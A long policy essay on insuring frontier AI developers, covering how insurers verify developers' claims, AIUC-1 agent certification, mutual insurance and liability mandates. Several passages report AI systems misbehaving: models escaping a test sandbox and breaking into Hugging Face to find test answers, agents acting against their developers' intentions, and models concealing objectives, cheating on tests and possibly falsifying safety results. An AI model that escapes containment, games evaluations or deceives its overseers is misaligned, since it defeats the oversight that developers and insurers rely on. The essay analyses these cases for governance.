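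Much of the evidence about a model's dangers comes from the company that wants the insurance. The developer chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to provoke bad behaviour, and selects which results to publish. Suppose a risky model has a 30% chance of passing a test on each attempt. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 83%. A report that the model passed would then be true but almost no evidence of safety, so the underwriter has to ask for the results of every run.

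Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but developers now hold back some of their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to vetted users because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws for a general release. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases, together with public tests that are now too easy for the best models, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk" (quoted by CSIS). Restricting release may well make the public safer, but it also stops underwriters from testing a model without the developer's permission. Some developers have let outside evaluators into their laboratories, but these evaluators do not work for the insurers.

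Few insurers employ anyone who could use such access well. Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, reported in February 2026 that insurers selling general liability cover did not model or price AI risks at all. Insurers could hire consultants, but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom offer to assess AI systems, and say that few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. These firms also lose nothing when a system they approved causes an accident.

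An insurer could afford a one-off inspection by itself, but employing ten specialists at $400,000 each would cost $4m a year, two thirds of the $6m premium in the earlier example. If the insurers of five developers shared this team, it would cost about 13% of their combined premiums. The specialists could also compare one developer's answers with another's.

### What a serious application would ask

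In *When AI goes off-script*, the law firm Browne Jacobson suggests questions for businesses that use AI agents. An underwriter might ask what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task, whether the business has written rules for AI, and how it finds employees who use unauthorised tools. These questions are sensible for a bank or a hospital, but a frontier developer could answer all of them well and still be training a dangerous model.

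The table lists questions that would suit a developer. "With access" means an outsider could check the answer today if the developer let them inspect its records or systems, or talk to its staff.

| Question for the developer | Can an outsider check the answer today? | How, and what would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which models can the public use, and what do their safeguards block? | Yes | Try to break the safeguards. A successful attack disproves the answer, but a failed one proves little. |
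| Which lawsuits and official investigations does the company face? | Partly | Search court records. Private threats and confidential inquiries would not appear. |
| Which accidents and near misses happened in the past year? | Partly | Ask affected companies and read internal incident logs. Nobody can list incidents that went unnoticed. |
| Which models does the company use only internally, and for what? | With access | Compare computing records and staff accounts with the list. |
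| What were the results of every run of every safety test, including abandoned runs? | With access | Compare test logs with computing records, then repeat a sample. |
| Who can copy the files that make up the model? | With access | Examine permissions and hire people to attempt a theft. |
| Can a model under test reach the internet? | With access | Attack the barrier from inside. A more capable model may find a way out that the testers missed. |
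| How quickly can staff shut down a misbehaving model? | With access | Hold an unannounced drill. |
| Have employees raised safety concerns that managers overruled? | With access | Interview staff in private and read internal messages. Some employees will stay silent. |
| Does the model hide its aims or abilities from its testers? | No | Tests may find examples, but no test can rule it out. |
| What is the yearly chance of a catastrophe? | No | The answer is an opinion. An outsider can check only the evidence the company used. |

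An outsider can check very little without the developer's permission, so an insurer's right to inspect matters more than the questions it asks. The American nuclear insurers' model policy lets them examine a plant and its operator's records at any time. An AI insurer could include the same right in its policy. If insurance were mandatory and every insurer insisted on this right, a developer could hardly refuse, but developers with something to hide would presumably buy coverage from any insurer that didn't insist.

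An insurer with inspection rights could catch most plain lies about conduct, such as reporting a test that never took place or a safeguard that nobody had switched on. But outsiders cannot settle the two questions that matter most for a catastrophe, and the developer may not know the answers either.

### When an honest developer is wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. CSIS recounts that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software containing them, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.

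If an underwriter had asked beforehand whether models under test could reach the internet, an honest engineer might well have said no. Afterwards, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had accessed, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. The same article reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their developers' intentions. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Somebody noticed all of these cases, so an insurer cannot use them to estimate how many the developers have missed.

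The problem may be getting worse. Anthropic states in its S-1 that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan). Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said its models learned to cheat and to hide their mistakes.

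Suppose that 20 models in 100 have a dangerous tendency, and that each of those 20 has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $1bn loss. Safety tests detect the tendency in 12 of them. Of the 88 models that pass, 8 are dangerous, so about one in eleven developers who honestly report no such tendency will be wrong. If the models get better at concealment and the tests detect only 6 of the 20, 94 will pass and 14 of those will be dangerous. The fair premium for a model that passed would then rise from about $9m to about $15m, even though every developer reported honestly. Without any test, the fair premium would be $20m.

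After an accident, even an honest developer would appear to have lied, because in this example only dangerous models cause losses. Whenever an insurer investigated a claim, it would find that the developer's answer had been false. California's rule allows rescission even for unintentional concealment, and it could be very harsh if courts applied it to answers like these. A careful developer would pay premiums for years and then lose its cover when it made the kind of claim it had bought the policy for.

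British law is more lenient, but the result could depend on how the developer worded its answer. If it wrote "we believe the model has no such tendency", it would have stated a belief in good faith, and the insurer would have to pay the full $1bn. If it wrote "the model has no such tendency", it would have made a false statement of fact. If the insurer could then show that it would have charged a premium of $100m, the true expected loss, instead of $9m, it could cut its payment to about $91m. Any competent lawyer would therefore tell the developer to qualify every answer, and the insurer would learn less.

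A rule that punishes only deliberate lies spares honest developers but also rewards ignorance, because a company that never runs a test can truthfully say it knows of no failure. The British duty to make a reasonable search would not clearly prevent this, because it concerns information already available to the company, and a tendency that stays hidden during testing is not available. The threat of losing cover also cannot make a developer reveal something it has not discovered.

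Underwriters can avoid much of this difficulty by asking what the developer did and observed, then judging for themselves whether the model is safe. A statement such as "We ran this test 40 times and the model failed three times" is true or false whatever the model's hidden aims are, and the insurer can check it against the logs. The policy could make an agreed set of tests a condition of cover, so that a developer could not save money by not testing. The insurer would then bear the risk that a model passed every test but was still dangerous. It should bear that risk because it can charge for it, and because a rule against false statements does not reduce it.

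Even the record of a test may be wrong if an AI system produced it. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misbehaving model could in principle falsify a result that its developer then passed on in good faith. An insurer relying on such records would need to see the original logs as well as the summary, and to rerun a random sample of the tests on computers that the developer's models do not control.

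## Audited standards as a condition of cover for AI agents

Some insurers already inspect AI systems before covering them. They mostly insure companies that sell or use AI agents, and they expect losses such as a wrong refund, a leaked customer file or bad legal advice. The most prominent seller is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. AIUC's early investors include a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC publishes a standard called AIUC-1 and sells insurance to companies whose agents meet it.

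### What an agent has to pass

The six parts of AIUC-1 cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. According to the listing for Cabahu's *axigetik*, a service that helps companies apply the standard, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. One clause, cited by Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups, requires companies to have outsiders test at least every three months for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Trout and colleagues point out that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations.

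To certify an agent, an auditor must examine its production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then be tested with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, counts more than 5,000 test scenarios in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), though many are variants of the same attack. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor has to pass new tests every quarter to keep it. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company that already manages its AI carefully may need only 5 to 10 weeks to get certified.

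An audit like this fixes a weakness of the cyber questionnaire. The president of ICS could sign an inaccurate statement about MFA because no outsider checked the servers. If an auditor had read the servers' configuration, Travelers would probably have learned that the statement was inaccurate before it sold the policy.

But the vendor still has a lot of control over what the auditor examines. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. It could certify its safest agent and let customers assume that the certificate covers the others. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient.

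### From test results to a price

Trout and colleagues want insurers to base premiums on tests. Ordinary performance tests estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks show how much damage a failure could do. The insurer multiplies the failure rate by the potential damage and by how much the customer uses the agent. It then adjusts for the agent's safeguards, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers suffer the same failure at once.

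Suppose an agent handles 2m calls a year and makes one costly error per 200,000 calls, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and a filter that halves the error rate should cut that to $100,000. The insurer could check the vendor's claims about the filter by simulating calls, but it would need millions of them to detect the difference. A test of 5,000 typical calls has a 97.5% chance of finding no errors without the filter and a 98.8% chance with it. Hostile prompts cause failures more often, so testing with them takes fewer runs, but it doesn't show how often real callers would cause the same failures.

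Trout and colleagues also suggest auditing a vendor twice, with time in between to fix problems, then charging more or refusing to renew if it doesn't fix them. AIUC does not appear to have published its discounts, and Mindgard found no public procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so outsiders can't tell how much a bad result costs a vendor.

### Who loses money if the certificate is wrong

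AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser says AIUC also runs the technical tests, while Mindgard says the auditors do. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, calls the standard independent, but the security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly.

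How much they would hurt depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is a managing general agent, not a licensed insurer. A managing general agent designs, prices and sells policies for an insurer, which pays the claims. Beazley is reportedly one of the insurers backing AIUC's policies. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the claims.

AIUC's policies cover up to $50m. If it earned a 20% commission on a $1m premium for a policy of that size, a total loss would cost the insurer $50m. AIUC would lose at most $200,000 on that policy, though it might also lose the insurer's backing. AIUC has a stake in honest certificates, but the insurer's stake is much larger, so the insurer should check AIUC's work as well as the customer's.

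ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, was the first to earn the certificate and the first to buy the insurance. Its policy dates from February 2026 and covers what its voice agents do for the customers who deploy them, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase have contributed to the standard, but their contributions do not mean that their own agents have passed it.

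### Munich Re and Armilla

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a different kind of cover, called aiSure, since 2018. CSIS explains that the underwriter and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system misses it. For example, a lender might insure a mortgage-screening tool against an error rate above 2%, and Munich Re would pay if the rate were 5%.

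When a policy covers a model's error rate, the insurer and the policyholder have less to argue about after a loss because they have agreed in advance on what to measure. An applicant also gains little by exaggerating its safety procedures if the insurer runs its own tests on the system, as Munich Re did with one mortgage-screening tool. But this kind of policy works only when errors are common enough to count and show up quickly, so it would not be useful for a model that might cause one catastrophe in 50 years.

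Armilla, another managing general agent, sells policies of up to $25m that cover hallucinations, poor performance and breaches of regulations. Chaucer and Axis, two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, underwrite the policies. Armilla warns American customers on its website that state insurance departments generally do not license or supervise these insurers. State regulators would therefore have less power to make these insurers share what they learn about their customers' AI.

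### Do certified agents fail less often?

In July 2025 Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani of AIUC, with Brandon Wang, argued that insurance, standards and audits strengthen one another. A standard tells companies which safeguards to use, and an audit checks that they use them. Insurers pay when an agent fails, so they have a reason to keep both strict. Their claims records also show which safeguards the standard should add or drop. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance offers a third way between government regulation, which is "hard to get right", and voluntary promises that AI companies were already weakening.

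Nobody appears to have published a comparison of certified and uncertified agents. The first policy is only about ten months old, so there can't be many claims yet. AIUC has estimated that publicly reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over that period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. AIUC-1 came out only in 2025, so it can't explain most of the fall. If AI agents in general are getting more reliable, certified agents will seem to improve even if certification has no effect. A fair test would compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones over the same months.

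The best evidence for the general idea comes from medicine. In the 1970s, about one anaesthesia patient in 10,000 died. American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers then began pooling confidential claims records to find out what had gone wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. By the 1990s the death rate was one in 100,000. Hospitals also got better monitoring equipment in those years, so the project wasn't the only cause of this impressive drop. The project depended on a large stock of shared claims records, which AI insurers do not have. Trout and colleagues expect competing insurers to keep their data to themselves unless reinsurers, industry bodies or governments push them to share.

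There also seems to be no public case of a vendor losing its AI cover over a false answer or a lapsed certificate. Trout and colleagues say that an insurer can have grounds to refuse a claim if the vendor fails to keep up with a standard. They compare this to cyber insurance, where a lapsed or misrepresented certificate for ISO 27001, a security standard, can lead to a dispute over cover. A certificate could also make it harder to refuse a claim, because AIUC sells the policy on the insurer's behalf and may have tested the agent itself. If AIUC missed a flaw, the vendor could argue, much as the governor's side did in *Carter v Boehm*, that the insurer had every chance to discover it.

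### What insurers and customers wanted

Two entrepreneurs who write as Flo and Rudolf spent a month investigating a similar business when Claude 3.5 was a current model. They talked to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers. They planned to start with AI tools for lawyers. If they could show that a tool made no more mistakes than a human lawyer, they could use human lawyers' claims history to price its policy.

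Flo and Rudolf found that insurers trust claims histories more than any other evidence. A managing general agent also needs a reinsurer to back it, and a start-up normally takes 6 to 24 months to find one. Flo and Rudolf did not find one and gave up, though they still thought the idea was promising for someone with better connections.

Customers' reactions in interviews were mixed. Several companies selling AI for legal work wanted a policy, and some would have paid immediately, but at least one needed it mainly as a formality in a contract. Many customers said the real damage from an AI failure would be to their reputation, which an insurance payment would not repair. In a later survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Buyers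 can easily say yes in a survey, so the interviews are probably a better guide to what companies would buy.

They suggest that many vendors value the policy and certificate mostly as a way to reassure their customers. Such a vendor wants to pass quickly and gains little from an auditor who digs for problems, unless its customers can tell a thorough audit from an easy one.

### Four proposals from CSIS

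Gregory Allen, who wrote the September 2026 CSIS report, thinks this market will grow too slowly without government help. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and Allen agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that even then it did little to improve security.

Allen would start with a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It would be based on a NASA system that has collected near-miss reports from pilots since 1976. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, with some legal protection for doing so. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and Congress would stop people who sue the company from obtaining the reports.

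That protection would help with the problem of cyber investigators not writing down their findings. The database would also give insurers some of the loss figures they lack. But an underwriter can't use an anonymous report to check a particular applicant's answers. Underwriters could check those answers against the compulsory reports only if the law gave them access.

Allen also wants the NAIC to bring state and federal officials together to advise on how broad AI exclusions should be and to map the losses that businesses can't insure. These officials would set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's began imposing a similar rule for cyber in 2019. An insurer that had to declare its AI cover would have more reason to start asking customers about AI.

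For catastrophes, Allen proposes a federal backstop above layers of private money, modelled on Price-Anderson. Congress would prepare it now but wait for incident data before setting the amounts. Allen's last proposal is that governments license independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI systems against specified safety outcomes, and speed up work on the standards these verifiers would use. Fathom, which paid for the report, developed this idea. Allen expects insurers to use the verifiers' findings alongside their own underwriting.

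### Nobody inspects the training run

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents that businesses deploy. It has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so an auditor can certify an agent without learning how the model's developer trained it, what the developer's unreleased models can do, or who could steal them. The section on society covers catastrophic misuse, but CompliancePoint's summary says companies must "implement or document" guardrails against it, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of these controls.

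The policies are also far too small to cover a catastrophe. They can pay strangers who sue over an agent's mistake, but a $50m policy would pay only 5% of a $1bn loss. Trout and colleagues leave such losses to other institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for frontier developers.

The proposed exclusion for failures of the underlying model could be very hard to apply. If an agent invents a refund policy, the insurer has to work out whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused it. This may require running the same prompts on the bare model and examining the vendor's logs. Hallucinations usually start in the model, so a broad exclusion could remove much of the cover vendors thought they were buying.

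Flo and Rudolf ruled out frontier developers as customers because these companies are big enough to bear most losses themselves and know much more about the risks than an insurer does. A mandate would make them buy cover anyway, but the insurer would still know less than they do.

Trout and colleagues do see a role for frontier developers, as a source of information about the vendors that use their models. A developer's records show which model a vendor uses, whether the vendor has switched off the content filter, and how often the developer blocks the vendor's requests. With access to those records, an insurer could check a vendor's answers throughout the policy year, but it would have no comparable way to check the developer's own answers.

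## A narrow mandate and an insurer owned by the developers

The most detailed plan for insuring frontier developers comes from Cristian Trout, who began publishing it in 2024 as an independent researcher and later joined AIUC. Its latest version would have the developers jointly own their insurer.

### Liability for the worst accidents

In 2024 Trout proposed that developers bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the way the model failed, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the people and property affected.

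Strict liability means that victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage, but it would lose most other defences. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, not from the bank or hospital that used its model. This reduces litigation and lets insurers commit all their capacity to one policy instead of spreading it across the developer and thousands of its customers.

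Limited liability caps the amount a developer can be held liable for. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that victims lose little if it is well above what the developer could pay anyway. Trout thinks a cap much higher than about $200bn would make developers do less without making them more careful. Anyone who thinks developers are moving too fast might see doing less as a benefit.

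The definition would cause problems in practice. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that the parties may disagree about what counts as an insurable AI incident. If the answer depends on what "easily could have" happened, the best evidence will usually be the developer's own records, so the developer has a reason to record little.

Trout would make insurance compulsory partly because some developers are judgment-proof, and partly to keep the safer ones from leaving the pool. Another reason is the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, and the developer leading the AI race may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A developer that sincerely puts its yearly risk at 0.1% would still pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of 2%. This is useful because penalties for lying don't correct honest mistakes.

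### When insurers make their customers safer

In December 2025 Trout addressed the objection that insurance makes customers careless. Insurers can still reduce harm overall, but only if correcting some other failure prevents more harm than the customers' reduced caution causes. So Trout first looks for what already makes an industry careless, then asks whether insurers have the means and motive to correct it.

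Sellers lose business when their products injure buyers, so they already have some incentive to make those products safe. A developer will win customers by reducing hallucinations, but it gains much less from preventing a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers. Trout therefore expects insurers to be most useful for rare accidents that cost more than $100m and hurt people other than the customers.

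The 2024 paper treated judgment-proofness as a central problem for AI. The later one finds, to Trout's surprise, that it matters less than other failures. Trout takes $20bn as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a bill of that size would not bankrupt them, though it could bankrupt a start-up. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash. The finding about judgment-proofness depends on the $20bn figure, because a $1tn catastrophe would exceed the net assets of any of these companies, though a $20bn policy would hardly change that.

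Trout considers the race between developers more important. A company that expects the winner to take most of an enormous market fears falling behind more than it fears an unlikely lawsuit. Developers also underinvest in safety research because competitors can copy the results. Suppose a $100m research project would cut the expected losses of each of five developers by $30m. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $150m. The developers share a reputation, so an AI accident like Three Mile Island would hurt the careful ones too. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

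Whether insurers correct any of this depends on the policy and the market. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. An insurer that covers rare disasters can't wait for claims data, so it has to model the danger and inspect the customer in advance. Insurers do worse when the technology or the law changes quickly, when harm appears decades after the policy, as with asbestos, or when hiring good lawyers saves them more money than improving safeguards. They also do worse when criminals cause the losses deliberately. Frontier AI has several of these features, since models change within months and much of the danger comes from misuse.

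Trout cites a 2019 study of drilling companies by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But drillers that can escape environmental costs through bankruptcy are the clearest case of the judgment-proof problem, so the result may not carry over to a company like Alphabet.

### Why the mandate should be narrow and deep

Trout prefers a "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate to a "broad, shallow and permissive" one. The narrow mandate would apply to a few major developers, require a large amount of cover for catastrophes only, and bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company.

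A mandate for routine accidents would change little, because customers already punish unreliable products and existing policies probably cover most small losses. But there is a gap in coverage for catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

A large policy also makes the premium large enough to matter to the developer. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $20bn loss, the fair premium for full cover is $400m. That would be about 1.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026, whereas the $6m premium in the earlier example was negligible. A safeguard that removed three quarters of the risk would save $300m a year, enough to employ several hundred engineers.

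But a developer that lied convincingly about that safeguard would also save $300m a year. Deep cover therefore raises the reward for deceiving the insurer as much as the reward for being safe, and it works only if the insurer can inspect the developer thoroughly. Trout accepts that moral hazard also grows with the policy limit.

Letting pure captives satisfy the mandate would defeat its purpose. In January 2026 Trout argued that they lack the independence to restrain their parent companies and do nothing to help developers cooperate on safety. Accepting them would also favour the richest developers, because smaller ones would still have to find an outside insurer.

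### How rivals would insure one another

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. All three authors work for AIUC, which could profit from a larger market for AI insurance. With its members' money at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pay for shared safety research. The authors think lawsuits do this badly, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

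In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's wooden houses often burned down. The mutual spread advice on preventing fires and encouraged owners to build in brick. A homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a mutual that insures the whole street benefits because it has fewer claims to pay.

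Trout suggests that if the developers did not form a mutual voluntarily, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to sell it through a joint underwriting company, a shared pool like American Nuclear Insurers. Trout expects this to cost developers more and make their relations with the insurer more adversarial.

A mutual would change who loses when a developer conceals a risk. The developer in the earlier examples understates its risk and so pays $5m a year instead of $20m. In a mutual of five members who share any shortfall equally, the missing $15m costs each member $3m a year on average. The developer still gains $12m a year, so shared ownership alone does not make lying unprofitable. But each rival member would gain $3m a year by exposing the lie, or $60m a year if the insured loss is $20bn.

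A commercial insurer would also lose money on this developer, but it would know much less about where to look for problems. Engineers at OpenAI and Google could read Anthropic's test logs and notice a missing experiment that no underwriter would think to ask about. This expertise is probably the rivals' main advantage as inspectors, and a mutual could use it by borrowing members' staff for its reviews.

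The members would also share an interest in keeping safety problems secret. After the 1979 accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built the reactor, and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted no more bad publicity. Members of an AI mutual might likewise insist that a rival fix a dangerous flaw but keep it secret. The law would have to require the mutual to report serious dangers to a regulator, as American nuclear insurers must when they suspend a plant's cover.

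Members might also go easy on one another, since each inspector's employer will be inspected in turn. If all five understate their risks by the same proportion, the mutual will be underfunded, but no member will be subsidising another, so none has much reason to complain before an accident. A reinsurer would have a reason to object because its own money would be at risk.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. The test results that matter most to an insurer describe what an unreleased model can do, which is also what competitors most want to know. The mutual could hire its own inspectors, bind them to secrecy and show members only a grade, but it would then benefit much less from its members' expertise.

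Competition law complicates this further. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but does not protect boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. Under a mandate, exclusion would shut the developer down, and its competitors would have made that decision, so a newcomer would need a right of appeal to someone independent. Nylen (2026) reports in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* that the Trump administration is considering updating its antitrust guidance on cybersecurity because of new AI threats. That might reassure companies that want to exchange warnings, but agreeing to delay a model would probably still be legally riskier.

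### Making rivals pay after the accident

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that developers pay for the catastrophic harm that another developer can't cover, without requiring them to share an insurer. If a developer with $10bn of assets caused $50bn of harm, it would pay its $10bn and the other developers would pay the remaining $40bn. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

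Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. To limit moral hazard, the rivals would normally pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. Friedman also considers an earlier trigger, in case bankruptcy would destroy valuable safety work or hand the company's assets to someone less scrupulous. The rivals' payments could then be loans to the developer.

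This plan gives rivals a stake in the largest losses, where the threat of rescission is weakest, but no right to inspect one another. They would have to negotiate that right among themselves, and Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow this. The formula wouldn't reward candour either, because a developer's computing power and revenue stay the same whether it reveals a failed test or hides it.

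Trout offers a discouraging precedent. From 1975, American reactor owners had to contribute after an accident at anyone's plant, yet they did not create a mutual or an effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. Regular premiums may get managers' attention when a possible future bill does not. But the contribution was at first only $5m per plant, so this was a weak test of a plan that could cost each rival $10bn.

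The two plans are compatible. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals to protect themselves from the shared liability, and notes that any catastrophe insurance they bought would raise the point at which rivals had to start paying.

### A mandate needs liability to insure

Compulsory insurance achieves little if victims rarely win in court. If the victims of a $1bn accident would win only one case in ten, the developer's expected liability falls from $20m a year to $2m. The safeguard that removes three quarters of the risk would then save the developer $1.5m a year, so the developer would not spend $10m on it, with or without insurance.

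Trout uses workers' compensation as an example of what clear liability can do. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery must have accounted for some of the decline.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises a model bill that would create strict liability for frontier developers. The bill would apply when an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1bn of property damage. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted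 on its own.

Businesses and individuals that only use the model would be exempt. A developer that released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release, even if someone else had modified the model. An insurer would have to price all five years of risk when it sold the policy.

The bill resembles Trout's 2024 proposal, except that the bill's summary lists no cap on liability and no duty to insure. Without a cap, an insurance mandate would still have to specify how much cover to buy, and a start-up could still owe far more than it had.

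The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would work better than new rules. But few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so. An insurer could not easily price liability this uncertain.

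Anthropic has concentrated on direct regulation. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company's draft federal bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1bn of damage. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

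In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Compulsory insurance is not among them. Evaluators embedded in the company could give a regulator much of the information that advocates of a mandate hope to get from underwriters.

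The European Union came closer to a mandate and then retreated. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Its draft capped compensation at €2m for death and injury and €1m for property damage. In Trout's terms, the proposed mandate was broad and shallow. The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove their cases but did not require insurance. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

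No current bill seems to require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. Strict liability alone might lead some of them to look for it, but they would find little available.

### Can anyone set the price?

Critics doubt that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout replies that insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well when they knew they were covering them, and badly when nobody had thought of the danger. Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) points out that the federal government has made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

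Such exercises are probably better at estimating the size of a loss than its probability. Experts can work out roughly what a week without electricity would cost a city, but they may disagree tenfold about how likely an AI system is to cause one. For a $20bn loss, raising the estimated probability from 0.2% to 2% a year raises the annual premium from $40m to $400m.

A mutual could tolerate this better than a commercial insurer. If it charged everyone too much, the surplus would belong to the members, and if it charged everyone too little, they would have to make up the shortfall. It would still need inspections and honest answers to know which members were riskier.

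### Lobbying and the displacement of regulation

Insurers sometimes lobby for safety rules. They campaigned to make airbags compulsory in new cars, and CSIS describes how they get local governments to adopt model safety codes by grading how strictly each community enforces them and basing prices on the grades. An insurer of frontier AI developers might similarly press for strict testing rules.

An insurer could also save money by persuading lawmakers to lower the liability cap. A mutual would have a particularly strong reason to try, because its owners are the companies that victims would sue. It would also hold the best data on AI accidents, so officials would find it hard to contradict. Lawmakers could partly guard against this by setting the cap and the required cover before the mutual exists, and by giving a regulator access to its data.

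The more serious worry is that politicians will treat insurance as a reason not to regulate. Trout said in 2024 that compulsory insurance could not fully replace regulation, but officials who want fewer rules can ignore that. Bessent and Sacks already present liability as better than regulation, and the head of the NRC has cited the nuclear industry's safety culture to justify fewer inspections.

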